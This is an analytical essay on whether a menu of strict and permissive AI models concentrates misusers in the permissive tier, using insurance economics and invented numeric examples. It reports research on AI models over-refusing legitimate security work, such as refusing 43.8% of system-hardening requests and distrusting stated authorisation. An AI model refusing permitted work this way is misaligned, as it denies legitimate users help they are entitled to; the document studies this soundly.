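# Whether a Choice Between Strict and Permissive AI Models Concentrates Misuse Among Users of the Permissive Ones

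## What is a menu of refusal strictness, and what would it mean for misuse to concentrate?

AI models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer most requests but refuse some, often because the answer might help someone commit a crime or hurt other people. A model's refusal strictness is how readily it, or a filter around it, refuses requests for this reason. Strictness varies between companies, between products of the same company and, increasingly, between settings that the user picks. A menu is a set of options that differ in strictness. The options that refuse more are its strict tier, and those that refuse less are its permissive tier.

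Companies offer such menus because no single level of strictness suits everyone. A hospital's security team needs to study attacks in detail, while a homework app for children needs hardly any such detail. But misusers, meaning users who want the model's help committing a crime or harming others, can also choose from the menu, and they have reason to prefer a model that refuses less often. If they choose the permissive tier, misuse may concentrate there. That would make the tier more dangerous to offer and perhaps easier to monitor, and it would affect who ought to pay for the harm.

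### Where a refusal comes from

A refusal can come from the model itself or from a filter around it. Developers train the model on examples of requests it should turn down, and it learns to write refusals the way it writes any other reply. The filter is usually a classifier, a separate AI system that reads the request, the answer or both and intervenes when it detects likely misuse. When Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it added classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. A request that triggers one of them goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. A refusal can therefore take the form of a weaker answer.

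A user who switches off a model's filter gets a more permissive model, but not necessarily one that answers everything, because the model's training stays in place. Filters block harmful output but "don't directly influence the model's behavior", according to Google's *Safety and content filters*. OpenAI removes the added filters on its GPT-5.6 Sol model for some verified customers, and the model still declines certain sensitive security requests, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*.

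### Dual-use requests and the intent behind them

The hard cases are dual-use requests, which can serve a legitimate or a harmful aim. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to scan private code for common security flaws. The code's owner might want this before repairing the code, and an intruder before breaking in. The paper extends the example into four escalating requests. The mildest is for syntax errors only, the second is for security flaws, the third is for an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw), and the last is for the model to find targets on the internet and run the exploit against them.

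Strictness here means the point at which a model starts to refuse. A model that won't write exploits turns away professional security testers, who write them under contract to show that a flaw is real. This is a false refusal, meaning the refusal of a legitimate request. But a model that writes exploits for testers will also write them for intruders.

The same problem arises with classifiers. A classifier scores each request for how harmful it looks, and the provider blocks requests that score above a chosen cut-off. Harmless and harmful requests overlap in their scores, so a stricter cut-off catches more of both. Anthropic chose a cautious setting for Fable 5 and said it would catch some harmless requests. The safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, counting both justified and mistaken interventions. A better classifier reduces the overlap, but no classifier based only on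 the request can distinguish between two users who type the same words.

False refusals can be common in work that sounds like an attack. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) examined 2,390 legitimate prompts from a student contest in which teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the prompts, counting evasive answers as refusals. They refused 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software and 43.8% of requests to harden a system against attack, which is much of what a defender does.

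Asking users to state their purpose did not help. The models refused 21.8% of prompts in which students said they were authorised defenders, compared with 11.6% of prompts in which they did not. When the researchers removed the claim and kept the tasks the same, the rate fell to 13.7%, so harder tasks do not explain the whole gap. Campbell and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to treat such claims as a trick. Treating them that way makes some sense, because the claim is easy to type, attackers make it too, and the provider cannot see a user's actual aim.

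The line between misuse and legitimate use is blurred in real requests. Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, searched WildChat, a collection of 3.2 million conversations between people and AI models, and found 14,727 English prompts about digital security and privacy. They sorted 450 of these by hand and found that 11.8% sought help with defence and 6.9% asked for something harmful or offensive. The harmful group included a request for a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) "for educational purposes", but also a question about opening a private browser window where an employer had disabled the feature, which few people would call misuse.

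The 6.9% is a share of prompts, so it doesn't measure the proportion of users with bad intentions. The prompts also weren't a representative sample, because Kim and colleagues drew 50 from each of nine topics, however common the topic was. They had already removed conversations flagged as toxic and prompts that opened with known jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards.

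### Three kinds of menu

Some menus consist of settings that anyone may change. The Gemini API, which programmers use to build software on Google's models, has adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content and jailbreaks. Each filter has four positions, which range from blocking anything with even a low probability of being unsafe to blocking nothing. According to Google's *Safety settings*, the filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, so customers start at the permissive end and may move towards the strict one. Even with the filters off, Gemini has built-in protections that no customer can disable, and Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the harms they cover.

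The content filters on Microsoft's Azure cloud service cover violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and they start at a middle setting that blocks content of medium or high severity. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, every customer can make them stricter or looser, but only approved customers can turn them off. Only "managed customers" may apply for that approval, and Microsoft is not currently accepting new ones. Microsoft keeps the approval rule in the newer version of the service, where it calls the filters guardrails.

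On both services, an app's developer chooses the setting for its users. Some products also let individual users choose. In Copilot Chat, Microsoft's assistant for workplaces, an employee can switch off the protection against harmful content for a single conversation, for instance to review evidence in a legal case. The employer's administrator decides which employees have this option.

Other menus offer the permissive tier only to users who pass a check. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered in two forms. Fable has strong safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos is for organisations that apply through Anthropic's verification programmes. OpenAI similarly reduces refusals for security teams it has approved. Menus with such a check are gated, while menus like Google's adjustable filters, whose permissive tier anyone can choose,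 are open. Azure's menu is open for most of its range and gated only for its most permissive settings.

The market is also a menu, though no single company designed it. A user who dislikes one provider's refusals can try another provider or an open-weight model, whose developer has published its weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) so that anyone can run and alter it. Some people have altered such models so that they seldom refuse, and some companies, including Venice.ai, sell access to these uncensored models. Campbell and colleagues give a rough idea of how much mainstream models differ. On the contest prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6%. All three models date from 2024, so the ranking is out of date, but a threefold difference on legitimate requests is enough to make people look for another model.

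### A menu that users may not know about

A provider can also run products of different strictness without telling anyone. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) compared the public websites of Gemini and ChatGPT with the developer interfaces to the same models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. During one week in October 2025, the researchers submitted 100 sensitive statements and questions to each, on religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality, and other topics such as drugs and crime. Human and AI judges then decided which reply in each pair the company had filtered or softened more. Neither company discloses a difference between the two channels.

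| Judge | Gemini: website stricter | Gemini: developer interface stricter | ChatGPT: website stricter | ChatGPT: developer interface stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human researchers | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

*Number of statements out of 100. In the remaining cases the judge saw no difference or no moderation.*

The website is stricter in every row, and Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that this difference is consistent. But the human judges, two of the study's authors working together, found almost no gap. If the two channels were equally strict, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as GPT-4o's 18 to 9 about one time in eight, and one at least as uneven as 18 to 13 nearly half the time. Claude Haiku's splits are far too uneven to be chance, but its verdicts on ChatGPT's replies matched the human ones for only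 14 statements in 100. A fourth method, a small classifier that rated each reply separately, found ChatGPT's website much stricter than its developer interface (86% of replies moderated, against 26%) but Gemini's website less strict (78%, against 89%). The study gives fair reason to think that strictness can differ between a model's website and its developer interface, but little idea of how much.

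Secrecy can limit sorting because people cannot deliberately choose a permissive option they have never heard of. Someone who tries both options may still find the permissive one by chance, and people whose requests keep failing have more reason to try both.

### Adverse selection and moral hazard

Economists who study insurance distinguish two reasons why the users of an option can be riskier than everyone else. The first is adverse selection, in which people who privately know that they are riskier choose the option that is worse for its provider or others. For example, customers who know that they drop their phones are the keenest to buy phone insurance, so insured phones break more often than others even if the insurance changes nobody's habits. The second is moral hazard, in which the option changes how its users behave, as when a careful customer buys phone insurance and then stops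 using a protective case.

Adverse selection among users of AI models would mean that a fraudster picks the permissive tier because he already intends to commit fraud. Moral hazard would mean that someone with no such plan ends up committing fraud because the model helps with it. Either would raise the share of misusers in the permissive tier, so counting them can't show which one occurred. The difference would show if the provider closed the tier, because the person who had no plan may give up, while the fraudster still has a strong reason to look for another tool.

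Sorting could also leave the permissive tier with safer users on average than the strict tier, if false refusals drive large numbers of security professionals and researchers to switch. Economists call this advantageous selection.

### Three claims about concentration

People who say that a menu concentrates misuse may mean one of three things. They may mean that the permissive tier has a higher misuse rate, which is the share of a tier's users who are misusers. They may mean that it has most of the misuse share, with more than half of all misusers in that tier. Or they may mean that the menu raises total misuse, which is the number of harmful requests that models answer across all tiers. An example with invented numbers shows how the first two can differ.

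| Tier | Users | Misusers | Misuse rate | Misuse share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90,000 | 900 | 1% | 90% |
| Permissive | 2,000 | 100 | 5% | 10% |

The permissive tier's misuse rate is five times the strict tier's, but nine in ten misusers are in the strict tier, so a provider that watched only the permissive tier would miss most of them. If the two labels were swapped, the permissive tier would contain 90% of the misusers at a fifth of the strict tier's misuse rate. This could happen if most people used the permissive tier, perhaps because it was the default.

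Whether the menu increases total misuse depends on what the same people would have used without it, which the table does not show. If each misuser makes ten harmful requests, of which the strict tier answers one and the permissive tier eight, the 900 misusers in the strict tier get 900 answers and the 100 in the permissive tier get 800, for a total of 1,700. If the provider had offered only the strict tier and everyone had stayed, the total would have been 1,000, so the menu increased misuse. If the provider had instead offered everyone a single model of middling strictness that answered two harmful requests in ten, the total would have been 2,000, so the menu reduced misuse even though its permissive tier has the higher misuse rate. And if the provider had offered only the strict tier but the 100 had taken their requests to an equally permissive rival, the total across the market would have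 been 1,700, the same as with the menu.

None of these measures accounts for how much damage each misuse causes. Linder and colleagues point out that a small fraction of cyberattacks causes a disproportionate share of the harm, and that much of the risk comes from a few highly capable attackers. Which models those attackers choose could therefore matter more than the choices of the other misusers.

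## Why would users with harmful aims choose the permissive option?

A strict model refuses misusers more often than it refuses other people, so misusers gain the most from a model that refuses less. They still may not become concentrated among the permissive model's users, because switching has drawbacks and other people have reasons to switch too. In the 1970s, economists began to work out how such choices sort people by studying markets where one side has information the other lacks.

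### Hidden quality

The main example in Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) is used cars. The owner of a car knows whether it is good or a "lemon", but a buyer can't tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is less than a good car is worth, so owners of good cars keep them, and most of the cars that reach the market are bad.

In the extreme case, nobody trades, even though every car could be sold at a price that benefits both sides. Suppose that the quality of cars ranges evenly from 0 to 2, that an owner values a car at its quality, and that a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. At any price p up to 2, only the owners of cars with a quality below p will sell, so the average quality of the cars for sale is p/2. Such a car is worth three-quarters of p to a buyer on average, so buyers won't pay p. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the owners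 of the best remaining cars then stop selling.

Akerlof applied the same reasoning to Americans over 65, who had great difficulty buying medical insurance at the time. Insurers could not solve the problem by raising the premium to match the risk, because as the premium rises, the people who still apply are increasingly sure they will need the insurance. This effect is called adverse selection, and insurance is its original setting.

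Akerlof's argument requires one side to know more than the other, and the less informed side to respond only to an average. Both conditions fit AI models fairly well, since the user knows the aim behind a request and the provider sees only the request. Akerlof also assumed a single product that people either trade or don't, which doesn't fit a choice between strict and permissive models.

### Contracts that make people reveal their risk

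*Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) models insurers that compete on how much cover they sell as well as on price. Suppose half of an insurer's customers have a 20% chance of losing $1,000, the other half have a 5% chance, and the insurer can't tell them apart. A policy that covers the whole loss must cost $125 to break even. A rival could then offer $900 of cover for $110. Low-risk customers would save $15 and give up cover that pays them $5 on average, so they would switch unless they were very averse to risk. High-risk customers would save the same $15 but give up cover that pays them $20 on average, so they would stay. The rival would collect $110 from each customer and pay out $45 on average, while the first insurer would collect $125 and pay out $200.

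Economists call an outcome in which both groups buy the same policy a pooling equilibrium. Rothschild and Stiglitz proved that it can never last under this kind of competition, so only a separating equilibrium, in which the groups buy different policies, can. High-risk customers buy full cover at a high price, while low-risk customers buy cheap partial cover, which insurers limit just enough to keep high-risk customers from wanting it. Even this outcome can fail if high-risk customers are rare, because sharing a policy with them then costs the others so little that a rival can attract everyone with a shared policy. Competition from another rival would then keep that shared policy from lasting too.

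In a separating equilibrium, insurers learn a customer's risk from the policy the customer picks. Designing options so that people's choices reveal their type is called screening. Offering both strict and permissive models might screen users too, even if the provider never intended it to.

Rothschild and Stiglitz assumed that insurance customers know their own risk, that they are otherwise alike, and that each buys only one policy. But they showed that customers don't need to know their own risk, as long as riskier customers differ from others in some trait that affects what they buy. So a choice between strict and permissive models can separate misusers from other users even if the misusers don't think of themselves as dangerous. A seller of fake health cures who believes in them still runs into the strict model's refusals, and so has a reason to switch to the permissive one.

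The assumption that people are otherwise alike is harder to apply to AI users. Azevedo and Gottlieb (2017) point out that customers in the model differ in only one dimension, although there is evidence that people's private information has several. AI users differ in how often they meet refusals, how much they need the answers, how much effort they will make, and how much they care about privacy.

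Offering everyone a single, moderately strict AI model is like selling the same insurance policy at the same price to customers of all risk levels. In both cases, a rival can draw customers away. An insurer's rival does this by attracting the safest customers, while a more permissive AI company would attract the people the first model refuses most, including the riskiest. It could still make money from them because it seldom pays for the harm they do.

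### The single-crossing condition

Separation works in the insurance model because a high-risk customer is always willing to pay more than a low-risk one for an extra dollar of cover. Economists call this the single-crossing condition. So if extra cover is worth its price to a low-risk customer, it is worth its price to a high-risk one too. *Non-Exclusive Insurance with Free Entry* (Dubey and Geanakoplos, 2018) uses the condition to show that riskier people never buy less insurance than safer people facing the same offers.

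Stiglitz later became more critical of the condition. Kosenko, Stiglitz and Yun (2022) call it very restrictive in *Bilateral Information Disclosure in Adverse Selection Markets with Nonexclusive Competition*, and note that it can fail when people with different risks also have different attitudes to risk.

A permissive model is less likely to refuse a request. Misusers will be more likely than other users to choose it if they will accept more cost and trouble to avoid refusals. Some evidence suggests that they have a lot to gain. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) scored how much practical help different models gave with simulated crimes. The choice of model mattered more than any other factor in the study. The most and least helpful models differed by 4.82 points on the study's scale, compared with 1.92 points between types of fraud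 and 0.35 between types of actor. Uncensored models gave more help than models with stronger safeguards, although they often added disclaimers or ethical advice.

The condition is less likely to hold when users with harmful aims are compared with professionals. A security tester whose income depends on the answers may go to more trouble to get them than a petty fraudster who can find an easier scam, even if the fraudster is refused more often.

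### A worked example

The AI version of the argument can be written as a simple rule. A user picks the permissive tier when

v × d > c

where v is the value to the user of having all of their requests answered, d is the reduction in the refusal rate, and c is the cost of switching, which includes the price, the effort and any risk. Take a security tester who values a year of answers at $1,000 and loses a fifth of them to refusals. If the permissive tier refuses nothing, switching is worth $200 a year to this tester, who will switch if the cost is lower than that.

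Suppose also that switching costs are spread evenly across people between 0 and v. Then a fifth of testers like this one have a cost below $200, and they switch. In general, the fraction of a group that chooses the permissive tier equals d, the refusal rate that the group avoids by switching.

In an invented example with a million users, the strict tier refuses 1% of ordinary users' requests, 20% of requests from people with legitimate dual-use work, and 60% of misusers' requests. The permissive tier refuses nothing.

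| Group | Users | Refusal rate in strict tier | Choose permissive tier | Stay in strict tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 949,000 | 1% | 9,490 | 939,510 |
| Legitimate dual-use work | 50,000 | 20% | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Misusers | 1,000 | 60% | 600 | 400 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 2% | 20,090 | 979,910 |

The permissive tier has 60% of all misusers but only 2% of all users, and its misuse rate is 2.99%, about 73 times the strict tier's 0.041%. Total misuse also rises. If each misuser makes one harmful request, the strict tier alone would answer 400 of the 1,000 requests. When users can choose between tiers, the permissive tier answers 600 and the strict tier answers 160 of the other 400, for a total of 760.

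Still, 97% of the permissive tier's users are innocent. Only one user in a thousand is a misuser, so even if misusers strongly favor the permissive tier, they remain a small minority there. Half of the tier's users have legitimate dual-use work, and nearly all of the rest are ordinary users who find switching easy. Knowing that someone chose the permissive tier raises the probability that they are a misuser from 0.1% to 3%, which is a large increase but a weak basis for accusing anyone.

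The permissive tier has the higher misuse rate if and only if a larger fraction of misusers than of other users chooses it. In the example, those fractions are 60% and just under 2%, so the numbers could be far off without changing the result. For instance, the 20% refusal rate for dual-use work may well be too low. If it were 43.8%, the rate Campbell and colleagues found for requests to harden a system, 21,900 people with dual-use work would switch, and the permissive tier's misuse rate would fall to 1.9%, still 45 times the strict tier's.

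The result is sensitive to the assumption about switching costs. Because everyone's costs range up to v, the value of the answers cancels out, and only the refusal rate determines how many users switch. If misusers cared twice as much about the answers relative to the cost of switching, all 1,000 would switch, and if they cared half as much, only 300 would.

### Changing the assumptions

The table below changes one assumption at a time and leaves the rest of the example as it was.

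| Assumption changed | Users of permissive tier | Misusers among them | Misuse rate, permissive | Misuse rate, strict | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,090 | 600 | 2.99% | 0.041% | 760 |
| Permissive model's answers are worth 10% less | 5,500 | 500 | 9.09% | 0.050% | 700 |
| Misusers fear being watched in permissive tier | 19,790 | 300 | 1.52% | 0.071% | 580 |
| Half of all users never switch | 10,045 | 300 | 2.99% | 0.071% | 580 |
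| 100,000 ordinary users want privacy or adult fiction | 119,090 | 600 | 0.50% | 0.045% | 760 |

If the permissive model's answers are worth 10% less to everyone, people switch to it only if the strict model refuses more than 10% of their requests. Ordinary users all stay with the strict model, half of the dual-use users who had switched go back to it, and the number of misusers in the permissive tier falls only from 600 to 500. The tier shrinks, but its misuse rate triples. At a 30% loss, only misusers still gain from switching, so the misuse rate is 100%. At 60%, the tier is empty. A provider that makes its permissive model worse to discourage misuse will therefore drive out innocent users first.

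This argument assumes that all users lose the same percentage of the value they get from a model when they switch to the weaker, permissive one. The most capable attackers, who may cause much of the harm, may also have the hardest tasks and so lose the most. If misusers lost 60% of the value and other users lost nothing, only the other users would switch, and misuse would be concentrated among users of the strict model.

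Misusers may fear that the permissive tier attracts more attention from its provider or the police. If this extra fear cancels out 30% of the value they get from the answers, as assumed in the table, half as many of them switch, but the permissive tier's misuse rate is still 21 times the strict tier's. Fear would have to cancel out about 58% of the value before misusers were no more likely than others to switch, and above that, they would be less likely to switch. Only the difference in fear between the tiers matters, because a misuser who expects the same scrutiny in both has no reason to avoid the permissive one.

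Many people never change a setting, out of habit. If half of each group stays in the strict tier whatever the benefit, the permissive tier loses half of its innocent users and half of its misusers. Its misuse rate stays at 2.99%, but its share of all misuse falls from 60% to 30%. Misusers may well be more likely to switch than innocent users, since they run into refusals more often, and that would raise the permissive tier's misuse rate.

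The default matters too. If people started in the permissive tier, nobody in this example would have a reason to leave, because the strict tier offers them nothing extra. The permissive tier would then have all the misusers, but its misuse rate would be only 0.1%. A customer with Google's filters off, for example, may never have changed the default.

Some innocent users want a permissive model because they expect it to keep their conversations private or because it will write adult fiction. If 100,000 of them choose the permissive tier for such reasons, its misuse rate falls to 0.5%, which is 11 times the strict tier's. The tier's share of all misuse and the total amount of misuse stay the same, because the misusers haven't moved. For the permissive tier's misuse rate to fall below the strict tier's, more than 60% of all innocent users would have to choose it, which would take about 586,000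 people choosing it for privacy or fiction.

A second motive can also reverse sorting in insurance. *Advantageous Selection in Insurance Markets* (de Meza and Webb, 2001) describes a market in which cautious people both buy insurance and take care to avoid accidents, while reckless people take few precautions and have little interest in insurance. As a result, the people with the most cover can be the safest. Something similar could happen if a permissive tier appealed to users mainly for reasons unrelated to refusals, such as being able to run the model on their own computers. It is less likely if the tier differs from the strict one only in what it refuses.

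### Where the comparison with insurance breaks down

An insurer pays for its customers' accidents, so it learns from claims which customers are risky and loses money if it misprices their policies. But when someone uses an AI model to commit fraud, the victim bears the loss, and the provider may never hear about it. A provider can therefore attract a very risky group of users without its finances showing it.

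The price of a permissive tier need not reflect its risk. Einav and Finkelstein (2011), in *Selection in Insurance Markets*, explain that insurance differs from most markets because demand and cost are linked. In the standard case, the customers who will pay the most for cover are also the most expensive to cover, and competition pushes the premium towards the average cost of whoever buys. An AI provider's costs, however, are much the same whoever its users are, because a phishing email takes about as much computing power to generate as a wedding invitation. The exception is when a court, a regulator or the provider's own reputation makes it bear part of the harm.

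*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a related gap between costs and incentives, in a market where one company develops an AI model and several others build products on it. The product companies bear the cost of safety accidents and pay the developer a negotiated fee. The developer may spend less on safety than would be best for the industry or for the market as a whole, because the fee doesn't give it the full benefit of a safer model. The paper deals with lower-impact errors and doesn't single out misusers. With misuse the gap could be wider, since the victims of a fraud have no contract with the developer and can't negotiate at all.

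The third difference is that someone can use both models. Rothschild and Stiglitz's result requires each customer to hold only one policy, because a high-risk customer who could secretly add a second would undo the separation of high-risk from low-risk customers. Dubey and Geanakoplos drop this requirement and find that everyone buys the same basic policy up to its limit, and only the riskier customers buy a second one, at a higher price. Kosenko and colleagues find a similar pattern, in which high-risk customers hide the second policy from the insurers that sold them the first.

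People who use AI models can easily do the same, keeping a mainstream model for most of their work and taking only the refused requests to a permissive one. Suppose the 20,090 people who chose the permissive tier in the example do this instead of moving over completely, and that everyone makes one request on average. The two tiers still answer 760 harmful requests in total, but the strict tier now answers 400 of them and the permissive tier 360. All 1,000 misusers have accounts in the strict tier. The permissive tier receives only about 2,455 requests, of which 15% are harmful, compared with 3% if its users had moved over completely.

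When users with harmful aims use both models, they send their harmless requests to the strict one, so harmful requests make up a larger share of the permissive model's traffic than if they used only that model. They all still use the strict model too.

### Could a permissive tier fall into a death spiral?

In an insurance death spiral, the safest customers leave, which raises the average cost of covering the rest. The insurer raises its premium to match, more of the safer customers leave, and the cycle repeats until nobody has cover. Siegelman (2004), in *Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets*, argues that this is rarely a serious problem in practice. The possibility is still worth examining for a permissive tier, because a tier in such a spiral would have a rising misuse rate until it closed.

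As long as the provider doesn't pay for misuse, the loop can't start, because an influx of misusers gives the provider no reason to raise its price. Suppose instead that each misuser in the permissive tier costs the provider $1,000 a year, that every user values a year of answers at $500, and that the provider sets each year's price for the tier at the previous year's average cost per user.

| Year | Price | Ordinary users | Dual-use | Misusers | Average cost per user |
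|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | 9,490 | 10,000 | 600 | $30 |
| 2 | $30 | 0 | 7,013 | 540 | $72 |
| 3 | $72 | 0 | 2,848 | 457 | $138 |
| 4 | $138 | 0 | 0 | 323 | $1,000 |
| 5 | $1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | n/a |

The permissive tier goes through a complete death spiral. Ordinary users leave as soon as it has a price, because avoiding a 1% refusal rate is worth only $5 to them. People with dual-use work are gone by the fourth year. Misusers leave last because they gain the most from the tier.

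The spiral isn't inevitable, though. If each misuser costs the provider $200 instead of $1,000, the price settles at about $12, and the tier keeps some 8,800 people with dual-use work and 575 misusers, for a misuse rate of 6.2%. *Unraveling versus Unraveling* (Hendren, 2014) sets out the condition that separates the two cases, using insurance. A market of Akerlof's kind collapses if and only if nobody is willing to pay the pooled cost of people riskier than themselves. Enough people with dual-use work will pay their share of the misusers' cost at $200 per misuser, but at $1,000 there is no price at which the remaining users would cover what they cost. Hendren distinguishes this collapse from the instability that Rothschild and Stiglitz found, in which people want to trade but no set of policies can last.

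Inconvenience could cause a similar loop even if prices stayed the same. If a provider responded to misuse by adding forms and delays for everyone in the tier, the users with the least to gain from it would again leave first. A burden that falls mainly on misusers would have the opposite effect.

The strict tier could also be the one that loses its users. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models pairs of strangers who cooperate or cheat through AI agents. Some people are selfish, and others are glad to cooperate if they expect the same in return. Each person picks either a "moral AI", which can only cooperate, or an unconstrained one, and can see which kind the other person picked. Selfish people never pick the moral AI. With the paper's illustrative payoffs and a population that is one-third cooperators, 60% of the cooperators pick it. The users of the unconstrained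 AI are then 83% selfish, compared with 67% of the population.

This sorting doesn't last, because selfish people exploit the users of the moral AI and earn more. Selfishness then spreads until nobody picks the moral AI. The outcome can differ if people can refuse to deal with anyone who uses an unconstrained AI. In one possible equilibrium, selfish people then pick the moral AI too, because otherwise nobody would deal with them.

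Both results depend on each side knowing which AI the other uses. Someone who receives an email usually can't tell whether a strict or a permissive model helped write it, so a fraudster who switches to the permissive model loses little trust.

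## What do insurance markets show about sorting by risk?

Economists have studied for decades whether riskier people choose more insurance, and the answer depends on the market. Buyers of annuities and members of some health plans sort themselves by risk. In other markets, people with more cover are no riskier than people with less, and sometimes they are safer. Insurers record both what each customer chose and what each customer later claimed, which makes insurance well suited to this research. *Testing for Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets* (Cohen and Siegelman, 2010) points out that in other settings, information about a person's quality is often "soft" and hard to verify. The aims of AI users are also hard to verify.

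### The positive correlation test

The standard method is the positive correlation test, which measures whether, among customers the insurer treats alike, those who choose more cover also have more claims. Comparing only similar customers matters because insurers already charge for the risks they can see. If city drivers buy more cover and crash more often, but pay a higher premium for living in a city, they aren't exploiting anything the insurer doesn't know.

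*Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance Markets* (Chiappori and Salanié, 2000) developed the usual form of the test and applied it to 1989 survey data on French motorists who had held a licence for less than three years. French drivers must buy third-party cover, which pays for damage to other people, and can buy comprehensive cover, which also pays for damage they cause to their own cars. *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance with Deep Learning* (Maliar and Salanié, 2024) used the same survey and counted claims among the 6,333 drivers who had held a licence for at most a year.

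| Cover | Drivers | Drivers with an at-fault claim | Share with a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party only | 3,998 | 302 | 7.6% |
| Comprehensive | 2,335 | 132 | 5.7% |

If cover and claims were unrelated, about 160 drivers with comprehensive cover would have had a claim, but only 132 did. So the raw figures point the opposite way from adverse selection. They also mix very different customers, since owners of old cars seldom buy comprehensive cover. To compare like with like, Chiappori and Salanié used a pair of equations:

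c = 1 if xβ + ε > 0

r = 1 if xγ + η > 0

Here c is 1 if the driver bought comprehensive cover, and r is 1 if the driver had a claim. x is everything the insurer knows about the driver and the car, and β and γ are weights estimated from the data. ε is everything else that affects the purchase, and η is everything else that affects claims. A driver with a high ε was more likely to buy comprehensive cover than the insurer would predict from x. If such drivers also tend to have a high η, the correlation ρ between ε and η is positive, and people with more cover are riskier in a way the insurer can't see. Estimating both equations together, assuming ε and η are normally distributed, is called a bivariate probit.

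Chiappori and Salanié also ran a version of the test without the equations. It groups drivers by several yes-or-no traits, tests for a link between cover and claims within each group, and checks whether the links are stronger overall than chance would produce. Maliar and Salanié (2022) describe this version in *Testing for Asymmetric Information with Neural Networks*, an early draft of their own study.

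Chiappori and Salanié were surprised to find a correlation close to zero by every method. They had used only 55 variables, so they could have missed a link that depended on some combination of traits they left out. Maliar and Salanié looked for such a link with neural networks, which fit the data much better, and found no positive correlation in any subgroup of reasonable size.

A result of zero rules out a strong overall link between cover and hidden risk, but it doesn't show that customers have no private knowledge, because two opposite links can cancel out. A fairly large difference in risk can also go undetected. With 6,333 drivers, chance alone can easily shift a simple correlation by 0.025 in either direction. A correlation of 0.025 would mean that drivers with comprehensive cover had claims about 1.3 percentage points more often than the others. Because claims are rare, that is almost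 a fifth of the average rate.

The problem is worse for misuse, which is even rarer. In the worked example with a million users, the permissive tier's misuse rate is 73 times the strict tier's, but the simple correlation between choosing that tier and being a misuser is only 0.13. Anyone studying AI users should therefore look at the ratio of the two misuse rates as well as the correlation.

### Where riskier people chose more cover

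Cohen (2005), in *Asymmetric Information and Learning*, found sorting by risk among Israeli drivers choosing a deductible, the part of each loss that customers pay themselves. A low deductible was 60% of the regular one and raised the premium by 30%. According to a 2003 draft of the study, which covers 216,524 policies sold between 1995 and 1999, customers with low deductibles averaged 0.23 claims per policy, and those with regular deductibles averaged 0.18. Both figures exclude accidents that only customers with low deductibles could claim for. After adjusting for what the insurer knew, the low-deductible group still had about 20% more claims. The bivariate probit correlation between choosing a low deductible and having claims was just 0.057.

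Cohen attributes the different French result to new drivers not yet knowing how risky they are. *Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard in Insurance* (Abbring, Chiappori and colleagues, 2005) suggests that young drivers might learn this from near misses that the insurer never sees. Cohen's explanation is plausible, but the Israeli evidence for it is weak. The draft reports no significant correlation among Israelis with less than three years of driving experience. The margin of error for this group was about 0.12 either way, so their true correlation could have been as high as the 0.06 found among experienced drivers. A Dutch study, *Do the Better Insured Cause More Damage?*, repeated the French tests on drivers under 28 and also found no link.

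The Israeli insurer also learned how risky its customers were. Among customers in their first year with the company, those with low deductibles had 0.037 more claims per policy than similar customers with regular ones. After four years the gap was 0.008, too small to distinguish from zero. But the insurer was more likely to lose the customers it had learned the most about. In a typical year 70% of customers stayed, compared with 60% of those who had just made a claim. Israeli insurers don't share claims histories, so a driver with a bad record could switch to an insurer that didn't know about it.

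Sorting was much stronger in the British annuity market. An annuity pays its owner an income for life, so the riskiest customers for the insurer are those who will live longest. *Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets* (Finkelstein and Poterba, 2004) followed 42,054 annuities that one company sold between 1981 and 1998. Most buyers had to turn their retirement savings into an annuity by law but could choose which kind. The rest bought voluntarily. The company set its prices by age and sex alone.

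| Feature of the annuity | Required purchases | Voluntary purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Payments rise with inflation | −5.3 | −18.5 |
| Payments rise by a fixed percentage each year | −7.2 | −15.2 |
| Payments guaranteed for some years even after death | +0.7 | +4.6 |
| First year's payments are £1,000 higher | −0.3 | +0.3 |

*Difference in the chance of dying within five years of purchase, in percentage points, after adjusting for age, sex and other details. Overall, 11% of buyers in the first column and 23% in the second died within five years.*

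Annuity buyers who chose rising payments lived much longer than other people of the same age and sex. A rising annuity pays little at first and more later, so it suits only someone who expects to live long enough to collect the larger payments. A guarantee is worth most to the heirs of someone who dies early, and the voluntary buyers who chose one died sooner. The size of the annuity had almost no relation to how long buyers lived, although in theory a long-lived person should want a bigger one. Most studies of insurance, including the French one, had looked only at the amount of cover and could have missed sorting on other features. Finkelstein and Poterba argue that moral hazard is probably slight here, because few people will live much longer just because they own an annuity.

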